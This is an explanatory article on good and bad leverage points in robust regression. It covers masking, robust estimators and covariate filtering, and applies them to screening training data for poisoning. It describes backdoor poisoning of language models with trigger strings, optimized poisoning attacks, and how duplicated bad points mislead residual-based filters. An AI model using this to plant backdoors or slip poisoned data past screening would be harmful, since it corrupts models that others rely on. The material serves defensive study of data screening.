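# Good and bad leverage points in filtering training data for poisoning

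## Good and bad leverage points, and what poisoning adds

In regression analysis, a leverage point is an observation whose input lies far from those of the other observations. A good leverage point has an output that follows the pattern of the majority, and it makes the fit more precise. A bad leverage point has an output that departs from that pattern, and it can pull the whole fit towards itself. The distinction comes from robust statistics, which studies how to fit a model when some of the data do not follow it. It also matters in machine learning, where an attacker may plant false examples in a model's training data. Anyone screening such data will find many examples with unusual inputs, some of them planted and others correct but rare.

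### Residuals and leverage

Linear regression predicts a numerical output using a weighted sum of one or more inputs. With a single input x, the model is y = β₀ + β₁x + ε, where β₀ is the intercept, β₁ is the slope, and ε is a random error with mean zero and variance σ². The residual of an observation is its observed output minus the fitted line's prediction. Least squares, the standard way to fit the line, picks the intercept and slope that minimize the sum of squared residuals. After squaring, one residual of 10 counts as much as a hundred residuals of 1, so a line that misses many points by a little can have a smaller sum than a line that misses one point by a lot.

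Leverage concerns the inputs alone. Let X be the table of inputs, with one row for each of the n observations and a column of ones for the intercept. Least squares turns the observed outputs y into fitted outputs ŷ = Hy, where H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ is the hat matrix. Each observation has its own entry on the diagonal of H, its hat value h. If the output of that observation rises by one unit and nothing else changes, the fitted line at that point rises by h units. Hat values run from 0 to 1 and add up to the number of coefficients, so their average is that number divided by n. A common rule of thumb flags any observation with more than twice the average. For a single input,

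h = 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S,

where x̄ is the mean input and S is the sum of the squared deviations of all the inputs from that mean. No output appears in the formula, and the lecture slides *Unusual and Influential Data* make the same point for regression with several inputs.

Several inputs may differ in scale and may correlate with one another, so plain distance from the mean would mislead. The Mahalanobis distance MD allows for both: MD² = (x − x̄)ᵀC⁻¹(x − x̄), where C is the covariance matrix of the inputs. SAS's *Diagnostic Plots for Robust Regression*, a software manual page that summarises a 1990 paper by Rousseeuw and van Zomeren, gives its link to the hat value:

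h = MD²/(n − 1) + 1/n.

The two measures therefore rank observations in the same order.

In a small example, five ordinary points lie on the line y = x at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a sixth point, G = (10, 10), lies far to the right on the same line. The six inputs have a mean of 1.67 and S = 93.3, so the hat value of G is 1/6 + 69.4/93.3 = 0.91. This means that the fitted line at x = 10 moves by 0.91 for each unit change in G's output. G does no harm here, because the slope is 1 with or without it.

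G makes the slope estimate more precise. Under least squares, noise of variance σ² would give the slope a variance of σ²/S. (The example itself has no noise, to keep the arithmetic simple.) For the five ordinary points alone, S is 10 and the variance is σ²/10. Adding G lowers the variance to σ²/93.3, which cuts the standard error to about a third. Ordinary points with the same spread as the first five add only 2 each to S on average, so an analyst would need about 42 more of them to gain as much precision as G adds. *Econometric applications of high-breakdown robust regression techniques* (2017) calls good leverage points "very valuable". A screening rule that removes them loses precision, even when the fitted slope stays the same.

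### The four types of point

Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008), in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, sort observations into four types by whether the input is ordinary and whether the observation follows the linear pattern of the majority.

| | Output fits the majority's pattern | Output departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary input** | regular observation | vertical outlier |
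| **Atypical input** | good leverage point | bad leverage point |

The same error does very different damage in the two cells on the right. Adding a vertical outlier at (0, −20), 20 units below the line y = x, to the five ordinary points lowers the whole fitted line by 3.3 but leaves its slope at 1. The outlier's residual is −16.7, which is easy to notice. Adding B = (10, −10) to the five points instead changes the slope from 1 to −0.79, and B's residual is only −1.79, even though B also lies 20 units below y = x.

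The vertical outlier at x = 0 leaves the slope unchanged because it sits exactly at the mean of the inputs, but other vertical outliers can have a large effect. *Econometric applications of high-breakdown robust regression techniques* reports that removing one vertical outlier, Zambia, from a data set from the economists De Long and Summers drastically changed the results.

Bad leverage points often arise by accident. *Measurement Errors as Bad Leverage Points* (2018) traces many of them to incorrectly recorded inputs. The error moves a point sideways without a matching change in the output. Such points scatter to the left and right of the main cloud and flatten the slope of the fitted line.

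"Good" and "bad" are defined relative to the majority of the data, so they apply only when there is a majority. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw, 2026) states that methods that judge each observation as a whole need at least half of the observations to be clean. Below that share, the data give no more reason to choose the model the analyst wants than the one that generated the contamination.

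The borders between the cells are also less sharp than they look in the table. A much-studied data set holds 21 records from a plant that oxidises ammonia to nitric acid. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, class record 2 as a good leverage point. But the program of Leroy and Rousseeuw (1985), in *A Multiple Regression Technique for Detecting Outliers*, gave it a standardized residual of 3.74, well beyond the usual cutoff of 2.5. SAS found that record 2 turned from good to bad when the analyst replaced one robust fit (a fit that a minority of arbitrary observations cannot move far) with another. The choice of fit hardly matters for clear cases such as G and B, but real data will contain many cases like record 2.

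### Masking and swamping

B's small residual is an example of masking, in which outliers distort the fit so much that they no longer look like outliers. In least squares, a point's residual equals exactly (1 − h) times its distance from the line fitted to the other points. B lies 20 below that line and has h = 0.91, so its residual is only 9 per cent of that distance, or 1.79. The distorted line leaves larger residuals at other points, −3.21 at x = −2 and 3.93 at x = 2, and even the point at x = 1 fits worse than B. These ordinary points show swamping, in which outliers distort the fit so much that valid observations look like outliers.

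The line fitted to all seven points (the five ordinary ones plus G and B) has a slope of 0.07 and runs nearly flat between the two distant points.

| Points in the fit | Slope | h at x = 10 | Residual at x = −2 | Residual at x = 2 | Residual of G | Residual of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary | 1 | – | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Five and G | 1 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Five and B | −0.79 | 0.91 | −3.21 | 3.93 | – | −1.79 |
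| All seven | 0.07 | 0.48 | −1.68 | 2.06 | 9.5 | −10.5 |

In the last row, G and B have the same hat value because they have the same input, and their residuals differ in size by less than one unit. An analyst who looked only at these figures would find both points suspicious and have no good reason to treat them differently.

The same thing happens in real data. The page *Hertzsprung-Russell Diagram Data of Star Cluster CYG OB1*, in the manual for the statistics package robustbase, describes 47 stars, with the logarithm of surface temperature as the input and the logarithm of light intensity as the output. Forty-three of them belong to the main sequence, a steep band in which hotter stars are brighter. The other four are giants, which are cool and very bright. Rousseeuw and Hubert show that the giants pull the least-squares line so far that it slopes downward, although the main sequence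 slopes upward. The giants' residuals are then no larger than those of some main-sequence stars, so searching for large residuals would miss them. Rousseeuw and Hubert also fit a robust line by least trimmed squares, which follows the main sequence and lies far from the giants.

Rousseeuw and Hubert stress that the giants are "correct observations of members of a different population". An astronomer who wants the temperature–brightness relation of the main sequence should leave them out of the fit, but one who wants to know what the cluster contains should keep them. The label "bad leverage point" describes how an observation relates to a model, and it can apply to a correct observation.

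Masking can affect leverage as well as residuals. In 1984, Hawkins, Bradu and Kass built an artificial data set of 75 observations with three inputs, in which ten observations are bad leverage points and four are good ones. SAS's *Example 12.6 Hawkins-Bradu-Kass Data* lists Mahalanobis distances between 1.86 and 2.33 for the ten bad points, and 2.15 for observation 16, which is regular. Because the bad points sit together, they shift the mean towards themselves and inflate the covariance in their own direction. Only observations 12, 13 and 14 have large hat values, and all three are good leverage points. A rule that removed observations with high hat values would therefore discard three of the four good points and keep all ten bad ones. robustbase's *Hawkins, Bradu, Kass's Artificial Data* adds that distances from a robust centre easily reveal the whole group. In SAS's figures, all fourteen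 leverage points lie more than 29 units from a robust centre, while the regular observations that SAS lists lie within about 2.3.

Checking one observation at a time does not solve the problem either, because when bad points come in groups, deleting one leaves the others to hold the line where it was. If B had been the only bad point, an analyst could have refitted the line without it and seen that B was 20 units away from the new line. Leroy and Rousseeuw observed in 1985 that most diagnostics then in use deleted single points and often failed to find several outliers at once.

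### What changes when the errors are deliberate

Data poisoning means inserting or altering training examples to change what a model learns. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes attacks by their aim. An availability attack degrades the model on all inputs. A targeted attack changes its predictions on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor attack plants behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in an image.

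Such attacks can need very few examples. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025), changing the labels of two training images out of thousands makes a linear classifier read a handwritten 0 as a 4. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and then gibberish. One hundred documents were not enough, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

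For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens, the word fragments that such models process. At this rate of poisoning, a filter that wrongly removed one valid token in a thousand, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, would discard about 600 times as much valid text as there was poisoned text in the data.

An attacker also chooses where the errors go, whereas misread instruments produce bad leverage points in no particular direction. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) treats the placement of poisoned points in linear regression as an optimization problem with two levels. The inner level refits the victim's model on the poisoned data, and the outer level moves the poisoned points, both inputs and outputs, to maximize the refitted model's errors. In a test on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the attack changed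 the doses of 75 per cent of patients by an average of 93 per cent. Jagielski and colleagues also found that established robust methods, which statisticians had designed to withstand noise, performed poorly against these points. The attack had to keep its values within the range of the genuine data, so the poisoned inputs were not necessarily extreme on any single variable.

Attackers can also coordinate their points. In the seven-point example, a second copy of B is enough to mislead a filter that repeatedly removes the point with the largest residual and refits. The data then hold five ordinary points, one G and two Bs, so six of the eight points are still clean. The least-squares slope is now −0.27, the residual of G is 12.9, and the residual of each B is −7.1. The filter therefore discards G. The slope falls to −0.87, and each B is left with a residual of −0.93, smaller than those of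 four of the five ordinary points. The filter next removes the valid point at x = 2. Two identical errors could also arise by accident, for example from a duplicated record, but an attacker can create them at will.

Theorists describe the difference by how much the source of the errors knows about the sample. In the model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, a fixed share of the data comes from an arbitrary other distribution, chosen without seeing the sample. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) contrasts this with a "strong contamination" model, in which the adversary first inspects the sample and may then alter points as well as add them. For attacks that only add points, *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) proves that Huber's model is equivalent to its adaptive version, which the security literature calls data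 poisoning. This result concerns what some method can achieve and does not protect every method. The same paper notes that, as the sample grows, an adversary who has seen the data can completely change an algorithm's behaviour where one who has not can barely shift it. *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (2024) makes a related comparison with natural outliers, the extreme values that a distribution occasionally produces. Even for a task as simple as estimating a mean in many dimensions, some estimators withstand natural outliers but break down under adversarial ones. A filter's record on accidental errors is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against an attack.

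B resembles some poisoned examples but not others. An example with a backdoor trigger is like B because it pairs an unusual input feature with an output that contradicts the usual pattern. But a straight line cannot pass through both B and the five ordinary points, so B spoils the fit everywhere, whereas a neural network is flexible enough to learn the normal behaviour for ordinary inputs and another behaviour for the trigger. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who wants this outcome, and they warn that standard evaluations can miss it. In a clean-label attack, which NIST considers a realistic threat, the attacker controls the inputs but not the labels, so there may be no wrong output for a residual to reveal.

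### Can one filter remove B and keep G?

An outlier filter scores each training example and removes those that score above a cutoff. According to NIST, such cleaning relies on the premise that poisoned samples typically differ from regular ones. Rare valid examples, such as correct records from a small group of patients or correct sentences in a little-used language, also differ from regular ones. These examples are the general counterpart of good leverage points.

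On the seven points, neither the hat value nor the least-squares residual reliably separates G from B. The hat value is identical for both. The residual separates them only if the cutoff falls between 9.5 and 10.5, and with a second copy of B it ranks them in the wrong order. Measured from the line y = x, however, the residual of G is 0 and that of B is −20, so any sensible cutoff separates them. The difficulty is finding that line before knowing which points to trust. Hubert and colleagues regard fitting the line robustly and identifying the outliers as essentially equivalent tasks, since a robust fit reveals the outliers that matter and a complete list of those outliers would yield a robust fit. They start with the fit because they consider it easier to find enough good points than to find every bad one.

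Researchers and practitioners disagree about how far this can go. The most cautious would remove or downweight atypical inputs whatever their outputs, accepting the loss of G for the sake of safety. Others would measure the distance of the input and the residual from a robust fit separately, because only the two together distinguish all four types of point. A third group considers one combined score enough, such as an influence score, which estimates how much the model would change if a given example were absent. Still others reject all three views, arguing that no filter can separate planted examples from rare valid ones without further assumptions about the data or the attack.

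## The view that atypical inputs should be removed or downweighted

The simplest way to deal with G and B is to treat them the same way. Both lie at x = 10, and a rule that removes any point so far from the rest, or gives it little weight, keeps B from tilting the line, though it applies to G as well. The rule ignores outputs, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing them carefully. B gets the same treatment at y = −10 as at y = −10,000. The rule can also catch some clean-label examples, which have no wrong output to find, if their inputs are unusual. And because the rule runs before anyone fits a model, a distorted fit cannot mask the bad points.

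### Why limiting the residuals is not enough

Many robust methods leave the inputs alone and change how much a large residual counts. An M-estimator minimizes the sum of ρ(r/σ̂) over all observations, where r is the residual, σ̂ is an estimate of the noise scale, and ρ is a function that grows more slowly than the square. At the minimum,

Σ ψ(rᵢ/σ̂) xᵢ = 0,

where ψ is the derivative of ρ, and xᵢ holds the inputs of observation i together with a 1 for the intercept. In Huber regression, ψ equals the scaled residual up to a cutoff c and stays at c beyond it. Yu, Yao and Bai (2014), in *Robust Linear Regression*, give Huber's recommended cutoff as 1.345, which keeps about 95 per cent of the efficiency of least squares when the errors are normal. (Efficiency is an estimator's precision on clean data, compared with the best available one.) The function ρ is also convex, or bowl-shaped, so a computer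 can find the minimum reliably.

The cutoff limits ψ, but the equation multiplies ψ by the input, which is unbounded. Loh (2015), in *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators*, notes that an outlying input can therefore make its term in the sum arbitrarily bad.

The five ordinary points and B show how this happens. Let the noise scale be 1. In the equation for the slope, the ordinary points together contribute at most (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2)c = 6c, while B contributes 10c unless its residual is below the cutoff c. These must balance, so the line must pass within 0.6c of B. With c = 1.345, Huber regression gives a slope of −0.86, slightly worse than the −0.79 of least squares.

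The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of corrupted examples that can move its estimate arbitrarily far. Yu and colleagues give a breakdown point of 1/n for convex M-estimators, so one corrupted example among n is enough. Median regression, which minimizes the sum of absolute residuals, has the same weakness. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that median regression's error has no upper limit once an adversary can corrupt inputs, even in a model with a single input variable.

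### Weights that fall with leverage

In 1975 the statistician Colin Mallows proposed giving each term in the sum a weight that depends on the hat value:

Σ wᵢ ψ(rᵢ/σ̂) xᵢ = 0, with wᵢ = √(1 − hᵢ).

When G joins the five ordinary points, its hat value of 0.91 gives it a weight of 0.30, while the ordinary points get weights between 0.83 and 0.91. B would also get a weight of 0.30 if it replaced G. This reduces B's largest possible contribution from 10c to 3c, which the ordinary points can balance without the line passing near B.

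Schweppe's version, from the same year, uses the weight twice:

Σ wᵢ ψ(rᵢ/(wᵢσ̂)) xᵢ = 0.

When a residual is small, the two weights cancel and the point counts in full. A large residual contributes at most wᵢc. Loh describes Schweppe's estimator as dampening a residual only when it is large compared with the leverage of the input. The cutoff is 0.40 for a point at x = 10 and 1.23 for the point at x = 2. The stricter cutoff makes sense because high-leverage points pull the line towards themselves, which makes their residuals smaller. A least-squares residual has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − h), so dividing by √(1 − h) puts all residuals on the same scale.

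The table compares these methods on the small example. The true slope is 1, and the variances leave out the small effect of the cutoff.

| Method | Slope with B present | Variance of the slope with G present |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | −0.79 | σ²/93.3 |
| Huber regression | −0.86 | σ²/93.3 |
| Mallows | 0.54 | σ²/79.5 |
| Schweppe | 0.60 | σ²/93.3 |
| Removing the point at x = 10 | 1 | σ²/10 |

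Mallows weights increase the variance by 17 per cent when the distant point is G, far less than removing it would, but they leave much of the damage when the distant point is B. Yu and colleagues criticise both the Mallows and Schweppe estimators for losing efficiency because they cannot distinguish good leverage points from bad ones. That seems too harsh on Schweppe's estimator here, since G keeps its full weight as long as it lies close to the line.

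Adding a second copy of B causes a more serious problem. The two copies share their leverage, so each has a hat value of only 0.48 and a weight of 0.72. Together they can contribute 14.5c, while the ordinary points can contribute at most 5.3c, and both estimators again give a line that runs close to B. Yu and colleagues report that the breakdown point of either estimator is at most 1/(p + 1), where p is the number of unknown parameters. This limit is a third for a straight line and 1 per cent for a model with 99 parameters, and it would be practically zero for anything the size of a modern neural network.

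This happens partly because hat values are computed from the same sample that the attacker has corrupted. Loh also describes Mallows weights based on the size of the input, such as min(1, b/‖x‖), which give full weight to inputs up to size b and less to larger ones. With b = 2, each copy of B gets a weight of 0.2. The pair can then contribute 4c and the ordinary points 6c, and the slope is 0.46. But the analyst has to know in advance what size of input is normal.

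Huber himself argued in 1983 for reducing the influence of position only at very high leverage, where the hat value exceeds a bound of roughly 0.2 to 0.5. The fitted value at a point with hat value h has variance hσ², the same as an average of 1/h observations, so a hat value of 0.2 gives the fitted value the precision of an average of five observations, and 0.5 the precision of an average of two. A bound of 0.5 would downweight a lone G or B and no ordinary point in the example, but it would miss two copies of B, which have hat values of 0.48 each.

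### Filtering the inputs before the fit

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2025), in *Robust Regression with Covariate Filtering*, remove suspicious inputs altogether and then run a standard robust regression on the remaining data. They allow an adversary to corrupt both inputs and outputs. The filter aims for inputs that are nearly isotropic, meaning that they have about the same variance in every direction and no correlation. A filter of this kind typically works as follows:

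1. Rescale the inputs so that clean ones would have variance 1 in every direction.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of the inputs and find the direction in which they vary most.
3. If the variance in that direction is close to 1, stop.
4. Otherwise, score each input by its squared distance from the centre along that direction, remove some of the highest scorers, and return to step 2.

The fixed target in step 3 makes the filter much harder to evade than a hat-value cutoff. The inputs of the five ordinary points have a variance of 2, and adding two copies of B raises it to 21.8. The usual rule-of-thumb cutoff for hat values, 0.57 here, flags neither copy. An analyst who knew that clean inputs have a variance of about 2 would keep removing points until both copies were gone.

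The filter does not have to find every corrupted input. The proof in *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (You and Liu, 2026) relies on strong stability, which means that every sufficiently large subset of the remaining inputs has a mean and covariance close to the clean ones. A small group of leftover bad inputs therefore cannot have much combined leverage. The regression step then handles wrong outputs at ordinary inputs, such as the vertical outlier at (0, −20), which the filter cannot detect.

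The theorem assumes that clean inputs have mean zero, are isotropic, and do not have very heavy tails. The last condition is a limit on the fourth moment. For every direction v,

E[(v·x)⁴] ≤ C (E[(v·x)²])²,

where C is a constant. Normal inputs satisfy this with C = 3. You and Liu give the error for least trimmed squares, which fits the line to the observations with the smallest squared residuals. Let n be the number of observations, q the number of coefficients, ε the corrupted share and δ the accepted probability of failure. If the noise has a finite k-th moment for some k above 2, with σₖ as the corresponding measure of its size, the error in the coefficients is at most of order

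σₖ (q log q/n + ε + log(1/δ)/n)^(1/2 − 1/k).

An additional processing step improves this to

σ (√(q log(qn)/n) + √ε + √(log(1/δ)/n)),

which is close to the best possible. Pensia and colleagues show that Huber regression reaches near-optimal error without the additional step. With plenty of data only the term σ√ε remains, so corrupting 1 per cent of the observations costs about a tenth of the noise scale, leaving constants aside. That term does not grow with the number of coefficients, a clear advance on the 1/(p + 1) limit. With normal inputs of known covariance, as Diakonikolas and colleagues recount, efficient algorithms come close to an error of σε, or a hundredth of the noise scale.

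All of this depends on knowing the covariance of the clean inputs, which step 1 uses. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) studies normally distributed inputs whose covariance is unknown. It gives a fast algorithm with a prediction error of order √(εκ), provided that εκ is below some constant. Here κ is the condition number, the ratio of the largest variance in any direction to the smallest. At ε = 1 per cent, raising κ from 1 to 25 raises √(εκ) from 0.1 to 0.5. The algorithm also needs a number of samples of order d/ε⁴, where d is the number of input variables, or around a hundred million samples per variable at ε = 1 per cent.

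*Robust Sparse Regression with Non-Isotropic Designs* extends the combination of filtering and Huber loss to models in which only a few coefficients are nonzero. For normally distributed inputs, the method's error is of order ε^(3/4), which is better than √ε, but the sample size it requires rises steeply as ε falls. These results show what is possible in principle, but few analysts will have enough data to rely on them directly.

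Simulations give a better idea of how the filter performs at ordinary sample sizes. A simulation by You and Liu, adapted from Pensia and colleagues, had 200 observations, 40 inputs and heavy-tailed noise. They gave ten randomly chosen observations the same extreme value on every input, and set the outputs of those ten and of ten others to 200. The filter removed 30 observations. Over 50,000 runs, filtering substantially reduced the error of Huber regression. The inputs had tails just heavy enough to make the fourth moment infinite, so the filter helped even slightly outside the theorem's conditions.

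### What the filter gives up

Only ten of the 200 observations in that simulation had corrupted inputs, so at least 20 of the 30 that the filter removed had genuine inputs. Since the filter ignores outputs, about 19 of these would have been entirely valid. The main objection to screening on inputs alone is that it discards valid observations like these. The filter gives G and B the same score, so it can't remove B without also removing G, and the valid observations it discards tend to be those with the most leverage.

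Defenders of the filter can reply that removing good leverage points loses a limited amount of information, whereas B can do unlimited damage. Under the fourth-moment condition, removing a share α of the clean inputs reduces the variance in any direction by at most √(Cα) of its original value. For normal inputs and α = 1 per cent, this bound is 17 per cent. Removing the most extreme 1 per cent along one direction actually reduces the variance by only about 8 per cent, which raises the standard error of the slope by less than 5 per cent. The guarantee holds despite the loss of good leverage points because it assumes tails so light that these points hold only a small part of the total information. This is little reassurance in the six-point example, where G is a sixth of the data and accounts for most of the precision.

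The reply also assumes that one linear model holds everywhere. If it does, the five ordinary points are enough to estimate the line at x = 10 without G, though less precisely. For a more flexible model, G may be the only source of information about that region, so removing it could make the model's predictions there close to guesswork.

Diakonikolas and colleagues make a different case for keeping extreme inputs. They consider data in which an adversary can corrupt outputs but not inputs. An error of 1 in the output shifts the implied slope by 1 at x = 1 but by only 0.1 at x = 10, so distant points dilute errors in the output. For a model with one input they run median regression on only the points whose inputs exceed a threshold, the exact opposite of filtering. This lowers the error due to corruption from order σε to

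σε/√log(nε² + e),

where e is the base of the natural logarithm. With a million observations and 10 per cent corruption, the improvement is about threefold, leaving constants aside. Heavier tails would increase it. An analyst who has good reason to trust the inputs, perhaps because an attacker could reach only the labels, should therefore be reluctant to filter them.

With many inputs, however, the best estimator has to search every direction, which is computationally infeasible. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a broad class of efficient algorithms, those that use the data only through averages, cannot improve on σε by more than a constant factor. In such problems filtering loses little of this benefit, because no practical method is likely to obtain it.

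You and Liu question whether the filter is needed. They study regression that leaves out the largest losses at each candidate fit, a family that includes least trimmed squares. For linear models, they prove an error bound without filtering the inputs, requiring only that the inputs have a finite fourth moment. The bound depends on n, ε and δ as the first bound above does. It grows faster than that bound with the number of coefficients, but the same additional processing step can remove this difference.

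In You and Liu's simulation, filtering improved the trimmed version with squared losses only slightly and made the one with absolute losses worse. The unfiltered version with absolute losses had the lowest error of all the methods compared. Pensia and colleagues had found Huber regression more accurate than least trimmed squares, and You and Liu suggest that the difference may come from the optimization method. Trimmed losses are not convex, so a computer can settle on a poor fit. When it finds a good fit, filtering seems to add little. A bad leverage point lies far from a well-fitted line, so trimming removes it because of its output, while G can stay.

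## The view that two measures are needed: distance of the input and residual from a robust fit

Trimming can discard B and keep G because it measures their residuals from a line that B has not moved. Rousseeuw and van Zomeren (1990) turned this idea into a diagnostic that uses both the distance of an observation's input from a robust centre of the inputs and its residual from a robust fit.

SAS's *Combining Robust Residual and Robust Distance* summarizes the original version of the method. Its residuals came from least trimmed squares or from least median of squares, which minimizes the median squared residual. Its distances came from the minimum volume ellipsoid, the smallest ellipsoid covering at least half of the inputs. Hubert and colleagues point out that least median of squares and the minimum volume ellipsoid converge so slowly that their efficiency is zero in large samples. Later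 versions therefore use least trimmed squares for the residuals and the minimum covariance determinant estimator for the distances.

### Least trimmed squares

For each candidate line, least trimmed squares sorts the squared residuals from smallest to largest, adds up the first k, and ignores the rest. It then picks the line with the smallest sum:

minimize r²₍₁₎ + r²₍₂₎ + … + r²₍ₖ₎.

Pitsoulis and Zioutas (2009) call k the coverage in *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares*. Many papers write h instead, which is also the letter for the hat value. The line the method chooses is always the least-squares line for some subset of k observations, so the method searches for the k observations that a single line fits best.

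The coverage k determines how much contamination the fit can withstand. If no more than n − k observations are bad, at least one subset of size k is entirely clean, and its sum of squares is moderate. Every subset of size k contains at least 2k − n clean observations. If those are enough to determine a line, a line that the bad points have pulled far away cannot have a smaller sum. With p input variables, k = (n + p + 1)/2, rounded down, gives the highest breakdown point, about 50 per cent. For larger k, the breakdown point is about (n − k)/n. Hubert and colleagues usually take k = 0.75n, which tolerates 25 per cent contamination.

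For the five ordinary points, G and B, 0.75n is 5.25, which rounds down to k = 5. The line y = x passes through six of the seven points, so its trimmed sum is zero. No other line passes through more than two, so the fit is y = x. Adding a second copy of B doesn't change this fit, although it made the filter based on least-squares residuals discard G.

Trimming loses precision because it leaves out n − k observations even when all of them are valid. The usual remedy is reweighting, in which the analyst estimates the noise scale from the trimmed fit, then runs ordinary least squares on every observation whose residual is small relative to that scale. Hubert and colleagues report that this keeps the breakdown point and greatly improves efficiency. In the example, the second fit includes all six points on y = x, so the analyst regains the precision that G provides.

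The search is hard. With 75 observations and three inputs, k = 39 gives more than 10²¹ subsets. Fast algorithms start from many small random subsets and improve each one by alternating between fitting a line and selecting the k observations closest to it. They usually work well but are not guaranteed to find the best subset.

### Robust distances

The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) applies the same idea to the inputs. It uses the k inputs whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, roughly the k that form the tightest cloud. Their mean becomes the robust centre, and their covariance matrix, multiplied by a correction factor, becomes the robust scatter matrix. The robust distance is the Mahalanobis distance computed with these two in place of the ordinary mean and covariance matrix.

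Hubert and colleagues describe a case from a Philips factory, where engineers took nine measurements on each of 677 metal parts for television sets. The classical distances showed only a few isolated outliers. The robust distances showed that almost all parts from 491 to 565 deviated strongly, and that the process had changed after the first 100 parts. The engineers investigated and interpreted both changes.

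On the seven points with k = 5, the tightest five inputs are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Their mean is 0 and their variance, with divisor k − 1, is 2.5. This understates the spread because it uses only the tightest five of the seven values. Multiplying by the correction factor for normal data, about 3.1, gives a variance of about 7.8 and a standard deviation of 2.8. The robust distance of G and B is therefore 10/2.8, or 3.6. Their classical distance is only 1.42, which is another case of masking.

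### The outlier map

The outlier map plots the robust residual, divided by the noise scale, against the robust distance. Horizontal lines at +2.5 and −2.5 separate small residuals from large ones. A vertical line at √χ²(d, 0.975), where d is the number of input variables, separates ordinary inputs from leverage points. For normally distributed inputs, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, so about 2.5 per cent of clean inputs fall beyond this line. The cutoff is 2.24 for one variable and 3.06 for three.

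The line y = x fits six of the seven points exactly, so the estimated noise scale is zero and the residuals can't be divided by it. The table therefore assumes a known noise scale of σ = 0.5.

| Point | Least-squares residual/σ | Classical distance | Robust residual/σ | Robust distance | Type on the robust map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = −2 | −3.4 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.72 | regular |
| x = 2 | 4.1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.72 | regular |
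| G | 19.1 | 1.42 | 0 | 3.6 | good leverage point |
| B | −20.9 | 1.42 | −40 | 3.6 | bad leverage point |

The classical columns would make all four of these points vertical outliers. The robust columns put each of them in the correct cell.

The robust residual is enough to separate G from B. The distance is mainly useful for identifying which points with large residuals can do the most damage. *Econometric applications of high-breakdown robust regression techniques* warns that removing every point with a large robust residual may remove too many, and advises removing at least the bad leverage points. In one of its examples, a growth regression on 22 OECD countries, least-squares residuals revealed no outliers, but five countries had robust residuals beyond ±2.5. The paper kept Japan and Norway, which had ordinary inputs, and dropped Canada, New Zealand and Turkey, which had robust distances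 between 6 and 9.4. Population growth, which had been borderline significant, then had no significant effect.

Requiring both measures to be large also reduces false positives. In a million clean observations with normal inputs and normal errors, about 25,000 would exceed the distance cutoff and 12,400 the residual cutoff, but only about 310 would exceed both. However, this rule leaves vertical outliers in the data, and some of them matter, as Zambia did in the data of De Long and Summers.

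### Stackloss and Hawkins-Bradu-Kass

The stackloss data, 21 records from the ammonia plant, have three inputs. In Rousseeuw and Hubert's plot of robust residuals against robust distances, record 4 is a vertical outlier, records 1, 3 and 21 are bad leverage points, and record 2 is a good one. The same plot with least-squares residuals and classical distances flags none of the five. Record 2 is a borderline case, and SAS's *Example 12.7 Stackloss Data* places record 21 near the border between bad leverage points and vertical outliers.

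The artificial data of Hawkins, Bradu and Kass are a clearer test because they chose which points would be bad. The bad points, observations 1 to 10, have inputs near 10, 20 and 30 and outputs near 10. In SAS's *Robust Regression Examples*, all ten have large robust residuals and large robust distances, while the four good leverage points, observations 11 to 14, have large distances and small residuals. The map therefore classifies all fourteen correctly.

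Least squares residuals flag mostly the good leverage points in this data. *LAD Regression and Nonparametric Methods for Detecting Outliers and Leverage Points* applied the usual rule, which flags standardized residuals above 2, and it flagged one bad leverage point (observation 7) and all four good ones (observations 11 to 14). A filter that removed those five points would keep nine of the ten bad leverage points. The paper's own method uses least absolute deviations, also called median regression, and it flagged only observations 11 to 14, so a filter based on it would remove all the good leverage points and keep all the bad ones. This is consistent with median regression being robust to bad outputs but not to corrupted inputs.

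### The objection that robust methods flag too many points

Hawkins and Cook (1990) titled their published discussion of Rousseeuw and van Zomeren's proposal *Outliers Everywhere*. Fung (1993) stated the complaint directly in *Unmasking Outliers and Leverage Points*, writing that these methods "tend to declare too many observations as extreme".

Good leverage points are especially exposed to this error. Suppose the outputs in the small example did contain noise with standard deviation σ, and an analyst fitted the line to the five ordinary points alone. A small error in the slope grows with distance, so the residual of a perfectly valid G would have a standard deviation of

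σ√(1 + 1/5 + 10²/10) = 3.35σ.

It would fall outside the ±2.5σ band about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent if the true line were known. The problem shrinks as the clean core grows, but remains where data are sparse, as they are around rare valid examples.

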